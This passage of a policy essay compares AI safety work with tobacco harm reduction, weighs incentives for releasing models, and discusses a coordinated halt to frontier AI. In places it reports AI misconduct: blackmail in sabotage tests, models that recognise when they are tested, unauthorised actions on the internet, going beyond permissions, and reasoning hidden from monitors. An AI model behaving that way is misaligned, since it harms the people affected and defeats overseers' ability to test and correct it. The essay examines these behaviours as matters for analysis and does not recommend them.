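The original fault also resembles one in the tar test, whose settings dated from a time when nearly all cigarettes were unfiltered. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, its safety examples consisted almost entirely of conversations. This was adequate while people mainly used Claude to chat, but not once models could use tools to send emails or run programs without a person approving each step. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations substantially reduced misconduct, even though the tools were no use for the task. Claude Sonnet 4 was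 also sensitive to other small details, misbehaving more often in the sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

So far the parallel supports the critics, but the advice experiment does not fit it. No cigarette maker found a change that lowered smokers' exposure as much as it lowered the machine's reading. Kutasov and colleagues had similar success with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs. These reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the documents looked nothing like the test. The improvement persisted through later training. Teaching the reasons for good behaviour seems to change more than one narrow habit.

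Other research gives some support to both comparisons. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that removing examples of bad behaviour from a model's training material often fails to remove the behaviour. AI companies commonly train new models on answers written by older ones. For some faults, including blackmail, Engels and Nanda found small sets of questions for which deleting the answers made no difference, but replacing them with another model's answers removed the fault. They don't yet know what in the remaining text passes the fault on.

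*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which also came out of Anthropic's fellowship, provides more encouraging evidence. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that improved scores on public safety benchmarks for ten faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so working towards a test score can improve more than the score. The main restriction is that the faults must be well characterized, because a fault that nobody has described yet has no benchmark.

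Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less favourable summary from inside Anthropic. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He gives another reason for his team's work, which studies what happens inside models. Researchers have caught some misconduct by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this check may become less useful because one of Anthropic's newest models is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

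OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported a related problem, finding more signs than before that the company's newest model could recognise when it was being tested. A cigarette cannot recognise a test, so manufacturers had to design a low reading into the product. But a model might score well by behaving better whenever a situation looks like a test, even if its developer did not intend this. In this respect, AI safety tests could become less trustworthy than the smoking machine was.

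Developers can respond as tobacco regulators eventually did, by making the test more like real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attempt to forecast misconduct by simulating the work that OpenAI's staff give its coding agent. This is like setting the smoking machine to puff the way smokers do. But the simulation covers only the kinds of work people already give the model, and the most dangerous situations may be ones the model has not yet encountered.

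### Who published the gap

Philip Morris kept its evidence of compensation secret. Anthropic, by contrast, published its finding that one of its training methods improved a test score without improving results in separate audits, and it named the products trained that way. OpenAI published its finding about test recognition the day it launched the model. Health officials recommended low-tar cigarettes for decades partly because the companies hid what they knew, whereas anyone deciding how far to trust an AI safety test can now read about its weaknesses in the developers' own reports.

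The companies deserve more credit for publishing findings that are more damaging to them. *Teaching Claude Why* did Anthropic little harm, because it described a fault in older models together with a better method that Anthropic had already adopted. The report on unauthorised access to real computer systems was more embarrassing. Anthropic also said that METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, would review the incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made a separate incident public in August 2026, when it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

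Government testers give outsiders information that smokers' doctors lacked in the 1970s. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also includes alignment evaluations by the UK institute and by Apollo Research, an independent group. But the companies run almost all the experiments on training methods. Outsiders can test a finished model, but they can rarely retrain it to find out why it behaves as it does. They also cannot count the unfavourable results a company has withheld, and the anonymous accounts of OpenAI's review of research papers suggest that there may be some.

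Publishing a test's weakness does not make the test reliable. If a company discloses the weakness and then releases a model because it passed that test, the public is better informed but no safer.

### Do safer models get more use?

Compensation can take three forms here. A company may release a safer model sooner, customers may trust it with more important work, or more people may use it. The first is the most serious, because an unreleased model does no harm to the public.

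Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley". The company decides whether to release a model but bears only part of the damage if something goes wrong. Suppose the company would gain 10 from a release, and society as a whole, including the company, would gain 20. In a catastrophe, the company would lose 50 and society would lose 1,000. Releasing the model is then worthwhile for the company if the chance of catastrophe is below 10/50, or 20%, but worthwhile for society only if it is below 20/1,000, or 2%.

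| Chance of catastrophe | Does the company release? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 0 |
| 10% | Yes | −80 |
| 1% | Yes | +10 |

Safety work that reduces the chance from 30% to 10% leaves society worse off, because it persuades the company to release the model. Work that reduces it from 10% to 1% does a lot of good. The same research methods could therefore do harm one year and good the next. Guest and colleagues point out that a similar valley exists when a company decides whether to begin training a model, and that regulators or the public can be drawn into one too. They recommend licensing, so that someone other than the company decides how much risk is acceptable. They still expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall if governments and funders guard against these problems.

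The example assumes that a company would refuse to release a model with a 30% chance of catastrophe. Defenders of alignment work doubt this and argue that competition would force companies to release unsafe systems, so safety work mostly improves models that the public would get anyway.

Some history supports them. In early 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that threatened and insulted some of its users. Guest and colleagues say that existing alignment methods could have made it less blatantly misaligned, so Microsoft released it before doing what it could. Anthropic found the blackmail problem and several others through checks during Claude 4's training, and released the models anyway. The fault was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in either case, so these examples do not show what a company would do if it expected one.

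Guest and colleagues suggest the world may have been better off because Microsoft did not fix the Bing chatbot, since its outbursts made many people aware of alignment problems without doing much harm. Better training would have hidden these problems, and the methods available might not have worked on more capable systems. This is the same legitimation problem as in tobacco, where milder cigarettes made people less worried than they should have been.

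There is some direct evidence that companies encourage customers to trust safer models with more. In *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the model, OpenAI told customers that better alignment meant they "can delegate tasks with greater confidence". It supported this with a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. An earlier model, without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

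If customers respond by delegating more, the relevant sum has three parts:

total harm = failures per task × number of tasks × harm per failure.

Suppose failures per task fall by 90%, but customers then give the model three times as many tasks and trust it with more important work, so each failure does four times as much damage. Total harm would be 0.1 × 3 × 4 = 1.2 times what it was. AI use also isn't limited by population the way the number of smokers is, since one customer can run thousands of copies of a model at once.

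An advertisement encouraging people to delegate more to AI models is weaker evidence than a record of what they did. No published study appears to have measured how much extra authority customers give a model after its safety scores improve, or how many failures follow. AI companies could answer the question from their usage records by comparing customers who had read about an improvement with customers who had not.

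### Nielsen's argument against alignment work

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks the problem goes beyond compensation. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that much alignment work brings catastrophe closer even when it succeeds. ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI that can outperform people at almost any mental task.

Nielsen's argument begins with what Nick Bostrom named the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, that there may be some cheap, easily made technology, such as an engineered virus, that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one today. A superintelligent system would speed up science so much that it might find one quickly, and it would enable people who now lack the skill to make it. He thinks this danger comes from the system's power, whoever controls it.

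Nielsen argues that alignment does not remove that power and helps companies sell it. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed it from the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience. ChatGPT's success then attracted enormous sums to the race for more capable AI. Nielsen adds that one company's alignment work does not stop armies, criminals or enthusiasts from building or retraining systems without the same limits.

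He concludes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably raised the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad, and says he desperately hopes he is wrong. He does not recommend building unaligned systems. He would prefer people to strengthen governments, institutions and defences outside the companies, and he proposes asking whether any piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere.

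The link between alignment methods and commercial success is well supported. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, concerned better use of human feedback, the field that includes RLHF. Only one paper was about building misaligned models to study, and none was about limiting the damage a misaligned model could do. The companies have since published work on both subjects, and the count excluded unpublished research. Still, the pattern fits Nielsen's claim that the market pays mainly for safety that improves the product.

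That claim also weakens his case against individual researchers. If a method makes a product much more attractive, a company has a strong commercial reason to develop it, even without help from people worried about extinction. Christiano's work may have brought ChatGPT forward by months or years, but someone else would probably have found a way to make chatbots polite. Nobody can measure how much difference he made. The needle volunteers' case is different because drug dealers had no commercial reason to supply sterile syringes.

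Nielsen's argument also depends on misaligned AI being a secondary danger. If a superintelligent system might turn against people, it could kill them without anyone discovering a cheap weapon, and alignment would then be part of the main problem. Nielsen accepts that this could happen but says that whether people keep control is not fundamental, because the destructive power would exist either way. But control affects what people can do about that power. If they can control such systems, they might use them to detect dangerous research and defend against it, or build them to refuse to do such research.

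His argument applies most clearly to alignment training that makes a model more pleasant to use. It applies less clearly to tests for dangerous abilities, which add little to a company's sales and give governments information they need. Protection against theft is an awkward case for his own question, because it makes AI companies more powerful but also slows what he fears most, the spread of dangerous abilities.

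### When the risk falls on other people

Smokers and drug users mostly endanger themselves, though they can also harm others, for example through second-hand smoke or by infecting a partner. A catastrophe caused by AI would also harm people who had never used it, had no say in building it and could not have avoided it.

This removes one of the usual arguments for harm reduction, that adults should be free to take risks with their own health. It also strengthens the case for binding rules, because even people who oppose protecting adults from themselves usually accept laws against endangering others. On this point AI is closer to leaded petrol, which harmed other people's children, than to cigarettes.

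It also changes whom safety work helps. On King's account, a needle volunteer acts on a duty to the worst-off, but nobody owes an AI company such a duty. The duty is owed to the public, and an engineer who prevents a dangerous model from being stolen may be fulfilling it even though the work also helps the company.

Compensation is likely to be worse when other people bear the harm. Smokers who draw harder on a weak cigarette inhale the extra tar themselves, so they would have a reason to stop if they learned of it. A company that releases a model sooner because it is safer keeps the extra income and shares the remaining risk with everyone else. It would still have that incentive if it knew the full risk, so publishing the weaknesses of safety tests is not enough by itself.

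### A catastrophe that can happen only once

Public-health programmes deal with harms that happen thousands of times. A city can count infections and change its policy if the number doesn't fall. Health officials corrected even their advice on low-tar cigarettes, though it took decades. But nobody could learn from an AI catastrophe that killed most people or permanently took away their control of their future.

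It also leaves safety researchers with no count of cases to reduce. Even if the risk were the same every year, ten years without a catastrophe would be compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with an annual risk as high as 26%. In reality the risk changes with each new generation of models, so a good record is even weaker evidence of safety. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. These opinions are consistent because good behaviour from a system that people can supervise is limited evidence of how a system they can't supervise will behave.

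Many smaller AI harms can still be counted, including fraud, cyberattacks and incidents like the ones Anthropic reported. Harm reduction can work for these as it usually does, by counting the harms, making corrections and counting again. Nielsen expects this approach to go well in the short term, as it has with most new technologies, and to fail if capabilities jump faster than institutions can adapt. Small incidents may also be useful warnings of a large one if the same faults cause both.

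Partial safety has a different value when the harm can happen only once. If the annual risk of a catastrophe were 5%, a number invented for illustration, the chance of one over 20 years would be 64%. Safety work that halved the annual risk would lower that chance to 40%, which is a large benefit. Over 100 years, though, it would lower the chance only from 99% to 92%.

Halving the risk of catastrophe therefore mainly gives people more time. That has value in itself, since everyone alive gets to live longer, but it is worth far more if people use the time to reach a lasting solution, such as a reliable method of alignment or, if feasible, an enforced halt. Needle exchange does not depend on a later solution in this way, because a person who avoids HIV this year has gained even if the programme closes and the epidemic continues.

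False reassurance is also more harmful when the damage is irreversible. If safety work halves the annual risk but leads governments to put off a rule that would have ended it, the halving may do little good in the long run (see the figures above).

### Benefits that cigarettes never had

If cigarettes disappeared, the main losers would be smokers who enjoy them and companies that sell them. AI, by contrast, is already useful in science, medicine and ordinary work. Though pessimistic, Nielsen expects it to bring new treatments and materials, and calls the near-term benefits "real and profound". He compares AI to quantum mechanics, which led both to nuclear weapons and to much of modern medicine and electronics.

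The best outcome for health is that nobody smokes, and a safer cigarette is second-best at most. A safe and capable AI system, however, could be better than none. In that respect safety work is more like air bags than filters, because hardly anyone wanted air bags as a step towards abolishing cars. Restricting AI also means giving up more benefits than restricting cigarettes does, since a rule that delays a dangerous model may also delay a medical discovery.

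They do not show that any particular release is worth the risk. In the earlier example, a release is good for society if the chance of catastrophe is lower than the benefit divided by the loss, which is 20/1,000, or 2%. If the benefit were five times as large, the acceptable risk would rise to 10%. Existing models may already provide much of the benefit, in which case only the additional benefit of a more capable model counts.

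Waiting can be worthwhile even when the benefits are large. People who wait miss the benefits of those years, but a catastrophe could destroy all later benefits too. With the original figures, releasing a model at a 10% risk leaves society 80 worse off on average. Waiting until safety work has reduced the risk to 1% leaves it 10 better off, minus whatever people lose in the meantime. Someone who believes the risk is already far below 2% would release the model now, without necessarily valuing AI more than someone who would wait.

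## Is halting frontier AI more like user abstinence or like a product ban?

A company that chooses to wait for safer AI is practising abstinence, which protects the public only if other developers wait too. An enforced halt would be a ban on supply. Because so few companies build the most capable models, it would resemble the American ban on leaded petrol more than Prohibition. It would still be harder to carry out than the lead ban, because at least two rival governments would have to agree and inspectors have no simple way to test what a data centre is being used for.

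The difference matters because harm reduction assumes that the activity will continue anyway. Decades of failed bans supported that assumption for heroin. No government has yet tried to halt frontier AI, so the assumption needs other evidence for AI.

### How a halt compares with earlier cases

| | Suppliers | Dependence | Substitute | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstinence teaching | None, since each teenager decides | A strong desire, not an addiction | Sex with contraception | Almost impossible |
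| Heroin ban | Many growers, smugglers and dealers | Very strong | Methadone, where users can get it | Hard |
| Alcohol Prohibition | Many, including home producers | Strong for some drinkers | Few legal drinks | Hard |
| Australian vape rules | Importers, small shops, online sellers | Strong for many users | Pharmacy vapes | Easier in shops than online |
| Britain's generational tobacco ban | A few big manufacturers, many shops | Weak at first, since many of those covered have never smoked | Vapes, for adults | Easier in shops than between friends |
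| Leaded petrol ban | Four makers of the additive | None | Unleaded petrol | A fuel test |
| Halt to frontier AI | A few leaders, with others close behind | Mostly commercial | Existing models | Easy to find large sites, hard to know what they compute |

AI is similar to lead in its number of suppliers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead. It also names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, as developers of frontier models. The list is not complete, but all eight companies belong to two countries.

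A halt would stop companies from building more capable AI models, but the more than a billion people who use AI could keep the models they have. Widespread use, which defeated Prohibition, would therefore be less of an obstacle to a halt. Britain's generational tobacco ban similarly spares existing adult smokers. The companies and their investors would lose much more than users, because they have spent heavily in the expectation of selling better models.

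For most customers, existing models are a good substitute for more capable ones, though not as good as unleaded petrol was for leaded, because many customers want the extra capability. A government that wants AI to give it a military advantage over a rival has no substitute.

### Computing centres and chips

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in buildings that can use as much electricity as a town. Officials can find sites of that size from power contracts and satellite photographs. The chips also come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

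Governments could therefore do what worked with lead, which was to control a few factories instead of watching every pump. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

Chips are harder to police than tetraethyl lead because they have many legitimate uses. The same chips can train a new model, answer questions with an old one or forecast the weather. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. An inspector who found a data centre would still need the owner's records, or monitoring equipment on the chips, to learn whether anyone was training a forbidden model.

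Detection could also get harder each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing. Suppose a forbidden model needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year. After five years it would need about 3,100, which a company could hide much more easily. A halt might therefore weaken over time, as Prohibition did, unless governments lowered the permitted amount of computing as methods improved or restricted the research as well.

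### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

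The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that the order came after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations that the government had approved.

A government can therefore stop a leading AI company within hours, even when the company thinks the order is a mistake. Other companies noticed. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and did not get approval for a broad launch until July. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system in all but name, although Trump's executive order of 2 June stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory licences. *The Many Open Questions*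 (Conner, 2026) pointed out that in October the administration had still not published its supposedly voluntary framework.

The June order restricted who could use two finished models but did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones. Anthropic's other models stayed online. The company said the ability that had worried officials was widely available from rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If so, the danger remained after the order took a product off the market.

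The legal basis was also weak. A Harvard Law Review essay calls the export rules a strained fit, and notes that in May 2025 the Trump administration had itself rescinded a rule that would have covered model weights. Anthropic chose to obey while it negotiated. A company facing a permanent halt would have much more reason to go to court.

The episode is even weaker evidence about other countries. China's government could probably stop its own companies just as quickly, but an American order to an American company doesn't show whether China would want to. Moonshot unveiled a large new model, Kimi K3, on 17 July, 16 days after Fable 5 returned. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the crackdown could discourage people from relying on American AI at all. A ban in one country might then send customers to suppliers in another.

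### Why rival governments might refuse

Competition with China has already weakened American rules. Axios reports that Trump delayed an earlier version of the June executive order because he did not want to threaten America's lead. That version would have set up voluntary reporting on advanced models. He has also said the United States will do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a coordinated pause as an extremely complex form of arms control, in a section arguing that the AI race cannot slow down.

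Whether rivalry makes a halt impossible depends on what each side would gain by cheating. Suppose two countries each choose whether to pause or build. The numbers below are invented values that the first country places on each result.

| | The other country pauses | The other country builds |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 10 | 0 |
| This country builds | 8 | 4 |

Each country does best if both pause, but a country that pauses alone does worst. If *q* is the chance that the other country pauses, pausing is worth 10*q* on average and building is worth 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*), so pausing is better when *q* is above two-thirds. Two governments that both want a pause could still end up racing because neither trusts the other enough to pause, and good inspections could solve this problem.

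The problem is harder if building alone is worth 12. Then each country does better by building, whatever the other does, and trust is not enough. A pause would hold only if cheating carried a penalty, such as losing access to chips. If the penalty costs the cheat *F* and the chance of detection is *d*, the pause holds when

*d* × *F* > 2.

The penalty must be worth more than 2.5 if the chance of detection is 80%, and more than 10 if the chance is 20%.

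Favaro and Clark seem to think the second situation is closer to the truth. They describe an enormous incentive to cheat quietly, because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. As proof that rivals can verify an agreement, they cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors each checked that the other side had destroyed a whole class of missiles. But they add that such arrangements took decades to build, and that AI developers do not have that long.

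Profit gives companies a similar incentive, since each would like its rivals to slow down while it keeps selling better models. A national government can deal with this by binding them all at once, but no authority has that power over both the United States and China.

### Downloadable models as a leak

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy. Developers cannot recall published weights, so under a halt these models would remain an alternative that the authorities could not switch off. In that respect they would resemble the whisky smuggled under Prohibition, although the models are legal almost everywhere.

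Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how good this alternative is by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the best downloadable model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give a larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026 across a broad range of abilities, and its *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months for cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests may be more reliable. Raschka also notes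 that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

Suppose a halt applied to every closed developer and no one else. If the other developers' models improved as fast as closed models had over the previous 93 days, they would match the best closed model of 3 December by about 6 March 2027. They might take longer, because developers often train models on the answers of better ones, which would have stopped improving. Either way, this kind of halt would delay more capable models by months rather than years.

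A halt that also bound the developers of downloadable models would leak much less. A bootlegger can keep making whisky, but copying a model does not produce a more capable one. People could retrain their copies or build better tools around them, and some of those improvements might be dangerous. But moving far beyond the existing frontier would probably take another large training run, which requires chips and a visible site.

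Running the largest models takes a lot of computing equipment too. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights allowed other companies to run the model. This makes the model harder to suppress, but large hosting companies are easier to find than people who distill alcohol at home.

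Even if nobody ever trained another model, those already released would still pose some danger. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. American regulators would also struggle to stop further releases. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating downloadable models.

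### What developers and governments have said about a pause

In June 2026 several news reports gave the impression that Anthropic wanted everyone to stop. The headline of *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) also said that the company "urges a global pause on development". Dawn's headline was *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control* (2026), but the article said only that Anthropic wanted companies to consider a coordinated and verifiable pause.

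The source was *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on 4 June. In it, Favaro and Clark argue that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause work on frontier AI. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. It did not propose an immediate pause, and said that one company stopping alone would mostly change who was in front. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) followed the text more closely.

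Then in July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a public letter saying that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". They were again requesting an option, not a halt. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among the signatories.

AFP's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reports that by September Amodei had gone further and was advocating a coordinated slowdown. The June headlines were wrong about what Anthropic had written but not far from the position its chief executive later took.

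Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. Two days after that report, he publicly supported "pacing" AI development so that people could keep control of it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) adds that he accepted this would have a cost.

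Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and had stepped down as its chief executive in August, said the details of Amodei's proposal needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described an industry split over the idea within days.

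None of these leaders promised to stop alone, and the coordination they asked for does not exist. OpenAI and Anthropic have released more capable models since September, which is consistent with what the leaders said.

The American government has claimed the power to delay individual models but has not backed a general pause, and it still says it aims to lead. China's government does not appear to have taken a public position on a pause. So the developers have moved closer to accepting a slowdown than the governments that would have to enforce it have.

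Some critics object to any halt. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) points out that people demanded a pause three years earlier and "humans are still around". That is weak evidence of safety, because by the calculation used earlier for ten years without a catastrophe, three such years are compatible with an annual risk as high as 63%. But the critics' main claim is that the danger is exaggerated, and anyone who agrees can oppose a halt without arguing that AI is inevitable.

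### Forecast or excuse?

"It will happen anyway" can mean that somebody will eventually build much more capable AI, or that no rule could delay this by even a few years. The first claim is plausible, since knowledge spreads and computing gets cheaper. But it does not establish the second, which is the claim that would make a halt pointless.

Whether the premise is true can also depend on who states it. An engineer who resigns from an AI company can be almost certain that the work will go on. A leading company that stops might slow the field a little, or only lose its customers to a rival. The American government cannot truthfully say that American companies will continue whatever it does, because it could order them to stop.

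Each AI company's forecast is partly about what the other companies will do. Suppose three companies would each stop if the other two did. Each can honestly predict that its rivals will carry on, and carry on for that reason. All three predictions then come true, although all three companies would have preferred to stop. A volunteer handing out needles is not in this position, because the volunteer is not one of the sellers keeping heroin available.

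A company's forecast can therefore be correct and still serve as an excuse. The company's response when someone offers to change the conditions is more useful evidence. A company that sincerely regrets the race should support inspections and binding rules that would let everyone slow down together, even if they cost it money. If it opposes such rules, or adds new demands whenever someone meets the old ones, its appeal to inevitability is probably an excuse.

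By this standard, Anthropic's record is mixed. It says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law, and it has promised to research how a pause could work. But it objected when the government did block a release, on the grounds that the order lacked clear evidence and a proper procedure. In its June essay, Anthropic says a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but it does not propose any. A detailed proposal that Anthropic would accept for itself would be better evidence of sincerity than another statement of support.

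OpenAI's record gives more reason for doubt. It opposed California's 2024 safety bill, and Siddiqui reports that when Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause, the company was so short of computing capacity that it had stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Such a company may lose less by slowing down. That does not prove Altman was insincere, but his support for a pause would be stronger evidence of sincerity if OpenAI had capacity to spare.

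If the United States offered China a pause with inspections and a penalty for cheating, and China turned it down or broke it, people who predict that governments will not stop the AI race would have a strong case and their best evidence. The same would be true if China made the offer and the United States refused. Neither government appears to have made such an offer.

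## Should someone who expects alignment to fail still do safety work?

Someone who expects alignment to fail can still lower the danger by doing safety work, provided the work does not reduce the chance of a halt too much. The less they expect the work to achieve, the smaller the reduction they can accept. Some safety work probably makes a halt more likely, and they have good reason to do that kind.

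### How much chance of a halt is the work worth?

Let *q* be the chance that governments halt frontier AI if the person does not do the work, and let *C* be the chance of a catastrophe if they don't. Assume for now that a halt removes the risk completely. The total risk without the work is then

(1 − *q*) × *C*.

Suppose the work cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fraction *r* if there is no halt. It may also lower the chance of a halt by an amount *d*, perhaps because it makes the companies look responsible. The total risk with the work is

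(1 − *q* + *d*) × *C* × (1 − *r*).

The work does good if this is smaller than the total without it. *C* appears on both sides and cancels out, and rearranging gives

*d* < (1 − *q*) × *r* / (1 − *r*).

This is the same break-even rule as for total harm, with the chance that companies keep building replacing the amount of use. The table shows the most that the work can raise that chance, in percentage points, before it does more harm than good. The figures for *q* and *r* are illustrations, not estimates.

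| Cut in risk if there is no halt (*r*) | Limit when a halt is 10% likely | Limit when a halt is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |
| 5% | 4.7 points | 2.6 points |
| 20% | No limit, since only 10 points can be lost | 12.5 points |

Because *C* cancels out, two people who agree on the other numbers should make the same choice, even if one thinks a catastrophe is 20% likely without a halt and the other thinks it is 90% likely. Pessimism affects the answer through *r*, because a person who expects alignment to fail usually expects one more researcher, or even a hundred more, to change little. If *r* is 1% and *q* is 10%, the work does harm once it lowers the chance of a halt by about a tenth, from 10% to about 9%.

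One contributor to an online discussion, *I see no meaningful path to impact on safety*, gave researchers a chance as low as 5% of finding alignment methods good enough for superintelligence without slowing or stopping development. If nothing else could prevent a catastrophe, all alignment research together would cut the risk by at most 5%. One person's share would be far smaller, but so would that person's effect on the chance of a halt. For very small values the rule is roughly *d* < (1 − *q*) × *r*, so the answer depends on how the two effects compare.

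If *r* is larger than *q*, the work lowers the total risk even if it rules out a halt altogether. Someone who gives a halt a 1% chance and thinks a research programme would cut the risk by 2% can therefore ignore *d*. People have most reason to worry about *d* if they expect little from alignment work but think a halt is fairly likely.

If the work leaves the chance of a halt unchanged or raises it, *d* is zero or negative, and the condition holds for any *r* above zero. An alignment pessimist should then prefer doing the work to doing nothing, however little it achieves, though they might do more good in another job.

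A halt might also fail to remove the risk, for instance because it ended before anyone had solved alignment. If a halt only halved the risk, losing the chance of one would matter less. With *q* at 10% and *r* at 5%, the limit would rise from 4.7 points to 10, the whole chance of a halt.

### Does safety work make a halt less likely?

Nobody has measured *d* well, because that would require knowing how governments would have acted without the work. The available evidence is mixed.

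The main reason to expect a loss from safety work is legitimation, since voters who find AI more acceptable may press less hard for a halt. Wei Dai describes another reason in the November 2025 essay *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Company leaders and officials are unlikely to allow a model's release while safety problems they understand remain open, but they may overlook more obscure ones. Solving the well-understood problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the rest. Dai thinks that making an obscure problem obvious to decision-makers is almost as good as solving it. A reader with similar views was not very worried that progress on well-understood problems would give people false confidence.

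Small failures are worth fixing even if, as some people argue, fixing them removes warnings that might persuade governments to act. The next failure could do serious harm, the political response might never come, and a company could respond to an embarrassing incident by making its models look safer.

Events in September 2026 suggest that people inside AI companies can also make a halt more likely. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, resigned publicly over the risk of human extinction. His announcement had over 115 million views within a day or so, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, helped by AI company heads calling for a slowdown. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that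 key staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

Attention is only a proxy for the chance of a halt, and nobody can say how much of it would have come without Coxon. But people had reason to listen to him because he had worked there. If everyone who worries about extinction refused such jobs, the public would hear fewer warnings from people who have seen the most advanced models.

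### The case for refusing

Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that safety researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic can be expected to do more harm than good. Ellen says engineers make models more complex and connect them to more of the outside world faster than anyone can invent general ways to contain them. Competition changes the companies' priorities, and managers can tell a safety researcher to work on something else or leave. Ellen also argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models make them easier to sell, and that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic staff and win over politicians and customers.

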